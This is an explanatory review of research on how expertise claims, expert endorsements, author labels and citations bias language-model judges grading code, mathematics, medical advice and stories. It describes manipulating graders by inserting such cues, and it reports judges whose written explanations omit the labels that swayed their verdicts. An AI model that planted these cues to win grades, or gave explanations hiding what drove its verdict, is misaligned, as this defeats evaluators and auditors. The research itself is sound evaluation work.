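# Claimed expertise in responses graded by AI judges

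## What a model judge is and what counts as a claim of expertise

A model judge is a language model that grades text. It receives a question and an answer, usually from another language model, and returns a score, or it receives two answers and picks the better one. Developers adopted the method because human graders are slow and expensive, and because the early results looked good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

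An answer may open with "as a physician" or "as an expert in this field". These words don't make the advice that follows any more or less correct, but they might affect the grade. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, using related cues: a note that an expert approved the answer, a label that names an expert author, or a reference to a book. These cues differ enough that a result for one may not hold for another.

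### How a model judge works

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the text under evaluation, and $C$ is the context, meaning the instructions, the question and perhaps a rubric (a written list of criteria). The sign $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the model's output, which may be a number, a choice or a sentence. The joining matters most here because the judge receives a sentence about a drug and a sentence about the author's profession in the same input, and no step in the procedure removes the latter before grading starts.

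The prompts that Zheng and colleagues published are examples of $C$. The single-answer prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. Other designers prefer a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, or a yes-or-no question. The pairwise prompt tells the judge to explain its comparison of two answers and end with A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but it does not warn about credentials. The single-answer prompt asks for objectivity but has none of these warnings.

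A judge may be misled by the answers it grades even when it can answer the question correctly itself, as one of Zheng and colleagues' examples suggests. The question asks for the total price of ten books: five at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it gave the correct total, $280. When it had to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the three correct subtotals, added them up to $295 and declared that answer right. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models rarely make mistakes on sums like this. But the error came from the text being graded, and a claim of expertise would have to influence a judge in the same way.

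*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges used to measure other models' performance, to help improve models (where the score can serve as a training reward), and to label or generate data. A developer can also have a model write several drafts and let a judge choose the one that the user sees. The harm from a cue that changes the judge's scores depends on how the judge is used. Such a cue distorts the ranking on a benchmark, and when the judge is choosing among drafts, it can result in a patient seeing the worst one.

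### Five cues and one wrong answer

Suppose a patient asks, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Warfarin slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen interferes with clotting by a different mechanism and can make the stomach bleed. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the usual advice is to avoid the combination unless a doctor has agreed to it. A wrong answer would be "Yes. Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin at the normal dose." An experimenter can leave this answer as it is or add one of the following.

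| Cue | Added words | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise claim | "I am answering this as a practising physician." | In the graded text, in the author's own voice |
| Expert endorsement | "A clinical pharmacist has checked this answer and approved it." | In the graded text or in the judge's instructions |
| Author label | "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." | Outside the graded text |
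| Citation | "(Miller, *Safe Anticoagulation*, 2018, p. 143)", an invented reference | In the graded text |
| Inexperience statement | "I have no medical training myself." | In the graded text, in the author's own voice |
| None (neutral control) | "I am answering this on a Tuesday afternoon." | In the graded text |

The wording of the author label comes from *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), which placed such sentences after the two answers in the judge's prompt. Such a label carries the authority of whoever set up the evaluation. An expertise claim comes from the party being graded, which benefits from a good grade, so a sensible judge would trust it less. An endorsement is about whether the answer is correct, whereas "as a physician" describes only the person giving it. If labels or endorsements sway a judge, that is a reason to suspect expertise claims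 would too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

No language model is a physician, so an AI system that writes "as a physician" of itself makes a false statement. Zheng and colleagues tell the judge in their prompts that an AI assistant wrote the response, so the judge has enough information to recognize the claim as false. A judge that takes marks off for it may simply be grading accuracy. When the author is human, the same claim may be true, and the judge usually cannot check it.

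A claim of expertise in an answer is different from a persona prompt, which is an instruction given to the answering model before it writes, such as "You are an experienced pharmacist". The prompt may lead the model to describe itself as a pharmacist, but it may also lead it to mention bleeding, recommend paracetamol or write at greater length. If the resulting answer scores higher than one written without the prompt, nobody can tell from the scores whether the judge rewarded the claim to be a pharmacist or the advice.

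The term "authority bias" causes similar confusion. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a suite of tests for twelve biases of model judges, and defined authority bias as the tendency to give more credibility to statements by authority figures, whatever the evidence. But CALM tests for this bias by adding a fake citation to an answer, a method taken from an earlier comparison of human and model judges. The citation can be a book, a web address or a quotation from a famous person. The quotation does bring in an authority figure, but none of the three gives the answer's author a credential. CALM's figures for authority bias are therefore mostly evidence about references. The same is true of the figures in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which reran CALM's tests on 2026 judges and kept the fake citations.

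### Isolating the cue

In the basic experiment, the judge grades the warfarin answer twice, once plain and once with the added sentence, and every other word stays the same. However, the judge's verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to expertise.

One such reason is chance. A model that generates text with some randomness may grade the same input differently on a second run. Ye and colleagues measured this by repeating unchanged prompts. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.4% of its verdicts on plain repetition and 15.4% with a fake citation added, so chance could account for most of the changes in the fake-citation test. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by counting only the changes beyond those that repetition produces.

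The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, because in a pairwise test the judge may favour whichever comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65% of cases. The problem has shrunk since then, but not equally for all judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, language-model judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

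Adding any sentence also makes the answer longer and may distract the judge. The remark about Tuesday afternoon controls for these effects because it has eight words, as many as the expertise claim, and no bearing on medicine. If both sentences raise the score by the same amount, the word "physician" contributed nothing. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) used a similar length-matched placebo when testing a kind of expert endorsement, a note in the judge's instructions reporting an expert's verdict on the work.

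CALM's results show why such a control is useful. Besides fake citations, Ye and colleagues tested irrelevant remarks, such as a statement that one of the assistants loves eating pasta. GPT-4o changed 21.3% of its verdicts after a fake citation and 21.0% after an irrelevant remark, compared with 7.5% when the same judgment was repeated without changes. The comparison is rough because the remark was in the judge's instructions and the citation was in the answer, and because the citation test used fewer questions. Even so, it would be rash to conclude that GPT-4o reacted to the citations out of respect for authority.

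A control also has to be neutral for the question being asked. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues used notes about an author's identity, such as "refugee", with "software engineer" as the neutral note. That seems neutral for a question about poetry, but their questions include programming tasks, where "software engineer" is a credential, close to what an author label supplies.

What an experiment can detect also depends on which answer carries the cue. If the wrong warfarin answer is paired with a correct one, a judge that rewards expertise claims will make new mistakes only when the claim is on the wrong answer, while a judge that penalizes them, perhaps because they seem boastful or false, will do so only when the claim is on the correct one. Ye and colleagues put their citations on the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues added a test with citations on the better answer, because a fake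 reference may raise doubts about an answer as easily as it adds credibility.

### Four measures

The **score shift** applies when the judge grades one answer at a time. It is the average change in score when the cue is added:

$$\text{score shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{cue}} - s_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

Suppose a judge scores five wrong medical answers 3, 4, 2, 5 and 3 out of 10. When "I am answering this as a practising physician" is added to each answer, the scores become 5, 4, 3, 6 and 4. The mean rises from 3.4 to 4.4, a score shift of +1.0. If adding the Tuesday sentence instead raises the mean to 3.6, then 0.2 of the shift comes from adding a sentence and 0.8 from the claim of expertise.

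The **verdict shift** applies to pairs. The two answers keep their places and the cues change sides:

$$\text{verdict shift} = P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{expert, unknown}) - P(\text{picks 1} \mid \text{unknown, expert})$$

In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions. It picked the first answer in 62% of cases when labels attributed that answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and in 44% when the labels were swapped, a verdict shift of 18 percentage points. Because the answers stayed in the same order, subtracting one rate from the other largely removes any fixed bias toward the first position. The shift measures the combined effect of the two labels, and without a run that has no labels, we can't tell how much the expert label helped an answer and how much the unknown-source label hurt it.

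Marioriyad and colleagues describe this measure in their text as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures in their tables are differences like the one above. The two can differ widely. With 100 verdicts, a difference of 18 points could mean that 18 followed the expert label and none went against it, or that 28 followed it and 10 went against it. In the second case, 38 verdicts changed.

Neither measure registers whether the judge was right. The **harmful flip rate**, which Brown and colleagues use, does:

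$$\text{harmful flip rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right without the cue and wrong with it}}{\text{verdicts right without the cue}}$$

Say a judge grades 100 medical answers as safe or unsafe and gets 80 right. After a cue is added that favors the wrong verdict on some answers and the right verdict on others, 12 of the 80 correct verdicts become wrong and 6 of the 20 wrong ones become right. The harmful flip rate is 12/80, or 15%, but overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 74% because the 6 corrections offset half of the 12 new errors. Correcting a verdict about one patient's antibiotics doesn't help another patient whose warfarin answer is now misjudged.

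The measure starts from verdicts that were right the first time, so random variation can only make them worse, and even a second round without any cue would produce some "harmful" flips. Brown and colleagues ran each case three times with the cue and three times without, and took the majority verdict from each set of three, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

The **acknowledgment rate** concerns what the judge writes about its own decision:

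$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{explanations that mention the cue}}{\text{all explanations}}$$

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) counts a remark such as "the expert author provides more detailed reasoning" as an acknowledgment that the answer was labeled as an expert's. If 2 out of 100 explanations contain such a remark, the acknowledgment rate is 2%. A low rate is not a fault if the judge ignored the label. It is troubling if the label shifted the verdicts a lot, because a person who audits the explanations will then find comments on clarity and detail but no mention of the label. A high rate also needs checking, because some acknowledgments are what a good judge should write, such as "The author claims to be a physician, but the advice is dangerous."

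## Claims of expertise inside graded code and mathematics

Code is a good place to test claims of expertise because anyone can run a program to see whether its output is right. If a comment about the programmer changes a judge's verdict, the experimenter knows whether the judge has made a mistake or corrected one. Mathematics has much the same advantage. Two experiments, both from a group at Seoul National University and LG AI Research, put cues about expertise inside graded programs and mathematical solutions. One used third-person comments about the programmer and the other used an expert endorsement, so neither tested a plain first-person claim.

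### Comments about the programmer

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) opens with a program that should print the number of primes up to 300, which is 62. The program checks each number for divisors starting at 1, which divides everything, so it rejects every number and prints 0. The judge in this example noticed the error, but when a comment at the top credited the program to a code expert, the judge accepted it.

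To find out how often this happens, the researchers chose 200 problems from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a programming competition, for each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). They took one correct and one wrong program for each problem, all written by people, for a total of 2,000 programs. They removed every comment and then added a single line at the top. The judge received the task and the program but no test cases. It wrote out its reasoning and finished with "correct" or "incorrect".

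The added line came from one of two lists of ten templates, one for expertise and one for inexperience. A typical expert comment is "This code has been produced by an expert developer and guarantees a correct solution." A typical inexperience comment is "A beginner wrote this snippet, and it may be prone to significant errors." In another condition, the comment was just "correct code".

None of the twenty templates is in the first person, although the paper illustrates the inexperience cue with "I'm new to coding". The comments appear in the graded party's submission, as an expertise claim would, but without the first person they read like an author label, and a judge could take them for a note by someone else.

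GPT-4o was a lenient judge even without comments. It recognized 84% to 90% of the correct programs but only 56% to 63% of the wrong ones. Across C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, expert comments lowered its accuracy on wrong programs by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points, and the comment "correct code" lowered it by 9.0 to 12.3 points. Inexperience comments lowered its accuracy on correct programs by 4.2 to 6.4 points. In JavaScript, GPT-4o accepted about 87 of the 200 wrong programs when they had no comment, 90 with an expert comment and 111 with "correct code".

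These figures are for wrong programs with two of the cues and correct programs with the third. The score shift puts all three cues on one scale. If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, it is the change in the share of programs that the judge accepts. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over correct and wrong programs and over all the languages in which Moon and colleagues tested the judge.

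| Judge | "Correct code" | Inexperience comment | Expert comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +8.7 | −5.8 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +9.5 | −9.7 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +9.1 | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +16.5 | −9.3 | −1.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | +24.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +28.9 | −4.1 | +0.6 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B (Python only) | +2.0 | −8.5 | +4.5 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B (Python only) | +15.5 | −38.3 | +9.9 |

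For GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and LLaMA-3.1-8B, comments that the code was correct had the largest effect, followed by comments claiming inexperience and then comments claiming expertise. With GPT-4o-mini, however, inexperience comments had slightly more effect than "correct code", and both kinds of comment about the programmer hardly affected LLaMA-3.1-70B.

Expert comments had little effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its accuracy on wrong code changed by at most two points in any language, and on average it accepted slightly fewer programs with an expert comment than without one. But the comment "Correct code" made it accept 15 to 19 more of every 100 wrong programs.

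The last two rows come from the 2026 conference version, in which Moon and colleagues added two models specialized for programming, which departed most clearly from the pattern. CodeLLaMA-34B accepted 88% of correct Python programs without a comment but only 46% when a comment attributed them to a novice. With the comment "correct code" at the top, it accepted 98% of the wrong programs. It was also the only judge on which expert comments had a large effect. CodeLLaMA-7B accepted 89% of wrong programs even without a comment, so there was little judgment for a comment to distort. Specializing in code evidently did not protect these models, but both are old and weak compared with the other judges.

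### How much of this is about expertise

The expert effects in the first six rows are small enough to be plausibly due to chance. With 200 correct and 200 wrong programs per language, a change of one percentage point in either group is two programs. If adding any comment made a judge reverse 20 of 200 verdicts at random, a net change of two points would not be unusual. GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong code fell in all five languages, so a small real effect is plausible for that judge. For the other five judges, expert comments may have had no consistent effect.

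Moon and colleagues did not test a neutral comment to compare with the expert comments. The nearest substitute in their study is an unused function that they inserted into the program. It changed the accuracy of the six main judges by 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction, while the expert comments changed it by 1.7. The function is a poor control because it is much longer than a comment, but the result suggests that a few lines of irrelevant code affect a judge's accuracy more than a comment saying that an expert wrote the program.

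The two kinds of comment about the programmer can also serve as controls for each other, since each adds one sentence of similar length. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 7.5 points higher with expert comments than with inexperience comments. The gap was 8.3 points for Claude and 10.5 for GPT-4o-mini. These judges therefore responded to the content of the comments, and the inexperience comments accounted for most of the difference.

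It is harder to tell whether the judges responded to *expertise*. All ten expert templates contain a promise that the code works, and all ten inexperience templates contain a warning that it may not. A judge that rejects a beginner's program after reading "may be prone to significant errors" could be reacting to the word "beginner" or to the word "errors". A comment such as "A beginner wrote this code" on its own would separate the two, but the study has no such condition.

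Each expert comment combines a credential with a promise of correctness, yet for the six main judges it had a small fraction of the effect of "correct code" alone. So in these wordings the credential did not strengthen the promise. It may have weakened it, if the judges treated phrases like "ensures the right outcome every time" as advertising. The judges may also have been partly echoing the word "correct". They have to finish with "correct" or "incorrect", and the short comment puts "correct" at the top of the program, while only one of the ten expert templates contains the word. In that case, we could learn little from the effect of "correct code" about how judges treat assertions of correctness in general.

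Claims of inexperience counted for more than claims of expertise. A sceptical human reader might weigh them the same way, because anybody can claim to be an expert, while a programmer has nothing to gain by admitting to being a beginner. But a judge can read the program itself, and a beginner's correct program is still correct. Claude accepted 67% of correct JavaScript programs without a comment and 48% with an inexperience comment, so a student who added such a comment to a working program, out of honesty or modesty, would have been more likely to have it rejected.

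When the same comments attributed wrong programs to a novice, GPT-4o rejected 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points more of them. Its accuracy across correct and wrong programs rose by about half a point. The comments made the judge stricter without noticeably changing how well it told correct code from wrong code.

Overall accuracy can hide much larger effects than this one. LLaMA-3.1-70B was so strict that it rejected nearly half of the correct programs. With "correct code" at the top, it accepted many more programs, both correct and wrong. Its overall accuracy went up by about two points, even though the share of wrong programs it accepted rose from 21% to 43%.

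Moon and colleagues also looked at what judges wrote in individual cases where a comment had led them to accept a wrong program. In their examples of an expert comment and of "correct code", the reasoning was sound but the verdict was wrong. With renamed variables, the reasoning itself was flawed. These single examples can't establish how expert comments usually work. If the pattern is common, though, reviewers would need to compare the judge's reasoning with its verdict, because checking the reasoning alone would miss the error.

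The larger effect of "correct code" is the more worrying result for technical advice. A coding assistant has little reason to call itself an expert developer, but it may well say that its code is correct and handles every case. A judge picking among several drafts could choose one because its summary is the most confident.

### An expert's approval of flawed solutions

In the mathematics experiment in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added expert endorsements, such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly", to solutions that contained deliberate errors. All five of their templates mention a review by a mathematics expert, and one also mentions the expert's input into the solution. None of them includes a credential for the solution's own author.

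The questions came from six benchmarks, with up to 100 from each, and ranged from primary-school word problems to university mathematics. The researchers told GPT-4o to write solutions that contained errors of arithmetic, logic or notation and gave no hint of them. They then checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. A judge scored every solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, and replied with only a number. Since the endorsement changes none of these qualities, the score should have stayed the same.

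The main results cover 24 combinations of four judges and six benchmarks. The endorsement raised the average score in 18 of them. Hwang and colleagues report an average increase of 2.49%, but that figure covers only those 18 combinations. Averaging only the increases gives a positive result even if the endorsement has no effect, because random changes are increases about half the time. Over all 24 combinations, the average increase is about 1.5%, or 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

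Most of the increase comes from one judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, raised its scores by 4.6% on average. Its scores for flawed solutions from the MATH benchmark, already too high at 4.20 out of 5, rose to 4.45. Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from Alibaba, raised theirs by about 1%. GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the six benchmarks, by up to 2.3%.

A lower score may reflect good judgment, because the solution is wrong and a statement that an expert thoroughly validated it is probably false. Hwang and colleagues write that an ideal judge would detect manipulation and penalize it. GPT-4o gave only numbers, so its reasons are unknown. The scoring test also included no correct solutions. If GPT-4o takes marks off for any endorsement, it would equally penalize a correct solution that an expert really had checked.

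Hwang and colleagues tested ten more judges, and the expert endorsement raised scores in 40 of 60 combinations. In three model families, it changed the larger judges' scores less. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8.6% for the 1B model (one billion parameters), 5.4% for 3B, 3.4% for 7B, 1.4% for 14B and 0.9% for 72B. LLaMA 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 4.5%, while the 70B version raised them by 0.3%. GPT-4o mini lowered its scores by 2.7% and GPT-4o by about 1%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much less vulnerable, but this conclusion covers seven persuasion techniques together, including flattery and appeals to pity.

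The smallest judges could be erratic. An endorsement raised LLaMA 3.2 1B's average score on 40 competition problems from 3.07 to 4.69, and a sentence saying that 93% of people agreed with the solution raised it by a similar amount. On the other five benchmarks, the endorsement raised its scores by only 3% to 5%.

A small score shift can still decide a close comparison. Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 questions from MATH, in both orders. Without any endorsement, A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41%, and 23% were ties. When only A had the endorsement, A won 41%, B won 40%, and 19% were ties. In the scoring test, the endorsement had raised the same judge's scores on this benchmark by just 1.7%. Nearly all of A's gain came from comparisons that had been ties, so the endorsement seems to have worked mainly as a tiebreaker. This is tentative because the test used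 one judge and 100 questions, with no neutral sentence for comparison.

Real answers often contain several cues at once, and their combined effect may be larger than the sum of their separate effects. On MATH, the endorsement alone raised Qwen 2.5 14B's average from 3.57 to 3.63. A sentence suggesting that the judge had approved similar solutions before had the same effect. Together, the two sentences raised the average to 3.83, an increase about twice the sum of the separate increases. The extra length may also have contributed, but again there was no neutral text of the same length for comparison.

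### The same judges in both experiments

Four judges appear in both studies, and claims of expertise shifted each one's grading in opposite directions on code and mathematics. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B accepted slightly more programs when a comment credited them to an expert, but gave lower scores to mathematics that an expert had supposedly approved. LLaMA-3.1-70B did the reverse. Several of these changes are close to zero, and the reversal has many possible causes because the studies differ in the subject, in the cue and in whether the judge wrote out its reasoning. Still, it counts against the idea that a model favors work credited to or approved by experts to a fixed degree, which one could measure on code and then assume for other subjects.

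### A handbook note in the judge's instructions

A third experiment tested something less closely related to a claim of expertise. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) examined judges that compare two pieces of code, a task that matters when a system writes several candidate fixes for a bug and has to choose one. The study used 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench, each with one answer known to be right and one known to be wrong. The pairs cover writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests (small checks of whether a program gives the expected output).

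Zhao and colleagues describe their authority cue as a citation of an official standard, such as PEP 8, the style guide for Python. But the prompt they print instead contains a note to the judge that the first answer "aligns with recommendations from a standard expert handbook" and that the second follows "an alternative, non-canonical approach". This note is closer to an author label than to a comment in the code, though it describes the method rather than the person who used it. It also praises one answer and disparages the other, so the result combines both effects.

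In both repair and code-writing tasks, a note favoring one answer made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more likely to choose that answer. When the right answer came second in repair tasks, the model chose it 79.8% of the time without a note and 73.4% of the time with a note favoring the wrong answer. When the right answer came first, a note favoring it raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.2%. In code-writing tasks, accuracy fell by 3.7 points in the first case and rose by 4.2 in the second.

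On unit tests, the note lowered accuracy by 3.4 points when it favored the wrong answer and by 8.1 points when it favored the right one, so deference to a handbook can't explain both drops. The note may have confused the judge, since a unit test here is little more than an input and an expected output, and it's not obvious how one could follow a handbook. The figures may also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues report that their general-purpose Qwen judge returned a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs and often kept writing until it ran out of space. Its reported accuracies are mostly well above 44%, so they presumably cover only the comparisons it finished, and the note may have changed which ones those were.

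In the repair tasks, the note lowered accuracy much more on hard pairs than on easy ones. CodeJudgeBench rates a pair as hard if few strong judges get it right. With the note on the wrong answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on easy pairs, from 96.2% to 93.4%, and by 11.8 points on hard ones, from 54.5% to 42.7%. The note had little influence where the model could tell which repair worked, but pushed it below chance where it was already close to guessing. The pattern was the same but weaker in code generation, where accuracy fell by 0.1 points on easy pairs and 4.4 on hard ones.

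The judges in the two earlier experiments are models from 2023 to early 2025, and the tasks are beginner-level contest problems and mathematics with deliberately planted errors. Newer judges should find many of these errors on their own, so a comment or an endorsement should matter less. The effect's decline with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family is consistent with this. But developers also give better judges harder work, such as large changes to unfamiliar software, and there a judge may again be unsure enough for a sentence about an expert to change its verdict. Both research groups tried to remove the effects by changing the judge's instructions, with limited success.

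## Labels that name an expert author, and whether judges admit using them

An author label comes from whoever set up the evaluation, unlike a comment at the top of a program, which is part of the work that the judge grades. If credentials sway model judges at all, they should do so when they appear in an author label.

Marioriyad and colleagues tested author labels on two judges in September 2025. In a longer version from February 2026, they tested six: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and returned a choice and a short reason. The researchers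 made up all the labels. Some gave the type of author (expert, human, language model or unknown), and others gave the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, or the date of writing.

### The expert label

The 18-point shift in GPT-4o's verdicts on the factual questions came from comparing an expert label with an unknown-source label. When "written by a human author" replaced the expert label, the shift was 7 points, from 47% to 54%. Marioriyad and colleagues combine these results with others into a ranking: expert, then human, then language model, then unknown. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cite the ranking as a general finding about judges.

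The evidence for the top of that ranking is thin. The results for the expert label cover only one judge, GPT-4o, and only the factual questions. Neither version reports a direct comparison of "expert" with "human", so the expert label ranks above the human one only because 18 is larger than 7.

Whether that difference is real depends on how many verdicts went each way. Suppose that swapping the labels makes a share $f$ of the verdicts follow the expert label and a share $g$ go against it. Over $n$ pairs, the verdict shift and its standard error are

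$$\text{shift} = f - g, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f + g - (f-g)^2}{n}}$$

The tables give only $f-g$, so we have to guess at $f+g$. If no verdict went against the label, the 18-point shift has a 95% margin of about ±8 points. The 11-point gap between the two shifts then has a margin of about ±9, assuming the two comparisons are independent. If ten verdicts in each comparison went against the label, the margins grow to ±12 and ±15. So "expert" very probably beat "unknown" with GPT-4o, but the word "expert" may have added nothing to the effect of the word "human".

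The other labels show roughly how much a judge's choices move for no good reason. Gender labels shifted the six judges' choices by between −6 and +4 points, with no consistent direction. GPT-4o's shifts for gender and ethnicity were smaller, all between −2 and +2. Compared with those, its 7-point shift for "human" looks like a small real effect, and 18 points is well outside the range.

The labels also seem to have affected how strongly GPT-4o leaned toward the first position, separately from any preference for one source. Averaged over both orders of the labels, it picked the first answer 53% of the time when the labels were "expert" and "unknown", but only 41% of the time when they were "language model" and "unknown". The answers were the same, and swapping the labels should have cancelled out any advantage that one label had over the other. The verdict shift removes most of this effect.

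The expert label also identifies the author as both an expert and a human. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) suggests that the human label can matter on its own. People and models judged literary style, and the models tended to prefer passages labeled as written by a human author. When the researchers changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", the preference for the human was about as strong as before. The award evidently did not offset the AI label, at least in literature, so an AI system that truthfully described its medical training data might get less benefit than a human expert's label gave these answers.

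### Educated and uneducated authors

Verdicts shifted most when labels called one author educated and the other uneducated. The table gives the verdict shift on the stories and the acknowledgment rates on both sets.

| Judge | Verdict shift, stories (points) | Acknowledgment, stories | Acknowledgment, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3% | 3.5% |
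| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 13% | 76% |

A shift of 74 points means that, for at least 74 of the 100 pairs, Qwen3 chose whichever story had the "educated" label.

Comparing "educated" with "uneducated" authors is very different from testing a claim of expertise, because "educated" is a weaker credential than "expert" and "uneducated" is much more damaging than "unknown". Marioriyad and colleagues report no results without labels, so the reward for "educated" can't be separated from the penalty for "uneducated". In the experiments on code, comments claiming inexperience moved most judges more than comments claiming expertise did. The judges here may likewise have mostly marked down the uneducated author.

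A label also has more room to influence judgments of stories, since two competent stories may be about equally good and no fact settles the choice. The average shift across all labels and judges, regardless of direction, was 23 points on stories and 18 on factual questions. Even on the factual questions, Llama 3 shifted by 36 points for education, and the largest shift for any label was 51 points. These figures measure how much the labels influenced the judges. Marioriyad and colleagues do not report whether the labels made the judges choose worse answers.

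### What the explanations leave out

GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label in its explanations, although swapping the labels changed at least 18 of its 100 verdicts. Labels that contrasted a human author with a language model produced shifts of up to 45 points on the stories, and no judge mentioned them in more than 2% of its explanations.

Only three of Claude 3 Haiku's 200 explanations for its verdicts on the stories (two for each pair) mention the author's education, yet the labels changed at least 65 verdicts. Someone auditing the judge by reading its explanations would see comments on imagery and pacing and have no reason to suspect that the labels had affected its verdicts. Qwen3 mentioned the author's education more often, with 26 mentions in 200 explanations. But even if each of these came from a different pair whose verdict had changed, at least 48 of the 74 or more changed pairs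 would have no mention in either explanation.

On the factual questions, an auditor would do better with some judges, since Qwen3 mentioned education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 58%. But a mention does not show that the label made a difference. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%, but the shifts were −3 and 0 points. (A net shift of zero could still hide changes in both directions.) Explanations can therefore omit a label that decided the verdict or mention one that had no overall effect.

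The prompt's format may partly explain the judges' failure to mention the labels. It asks for the choice first and the reason second, with no other commentary, so a judge that follows the instructions has already given its verdict when it starts to explain. For the factual questions, the prompt also tells the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so we would expect the explanation to focus on those. Judges that reason before they choose might mention the labels more often, but this experiment can't be used to check that. Many real evaluations ask for a verdict and a brief justification in a similar format, and the only dependable way to test whether a label affects those verdicts is to change the label and see whether the verdict changes.

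### Newer judges and other author labels

All six judges were old by 2026, but two experiments suggest that newer judges don't completely ignore such labels, though neither experiment used a credential.

Chae and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score sets of 20 story ingredients from 1 to 7. Other models, or the judge itself, had picked the ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognize. The label described the set either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores with the first label. The average difference was about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true.

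Effects can be much smaller than this. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, put an author's name in the filename and asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing from 0 to 10. On 90 texts written by language models, the judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI system than when it named a person, a difference an evaluator could easily dismiss.

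Popov's results show that a small average effect can hide larger effects on individual documents. In an earlier test on four texts of his own, Gemini gave files "from Chen" and "from Sergey" about the same average score, but the Chen version scored 0.24 points higher on one text and 0.35 lower on another. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, less than a fifth of the variation due to labels was consistent from text to text. Popov had each version of his own texts graded 152 times, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Expert labels might also change the scores of particular answers more than the average suggests. Marioriyad and colleagues compared each pair only once per labeling and reported only totals, so their results can't show whether this happened.

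Academic reviewing offers a closer parallel to the expert label. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), researchers attached names and institutions to economics papers at random, then had four models rate the papers' prospects in the field's top five journals. Compared with an anonymous submission, an MIT affiliation raised all four models' ratings, by 0.11 points for LLaMA and 0.22 for GPT. A top male economist's name raised GPT's rating by 0.39 points, compared with 0.09 for a random man's name. The famous name had no detectable effect on Claude's ratings.

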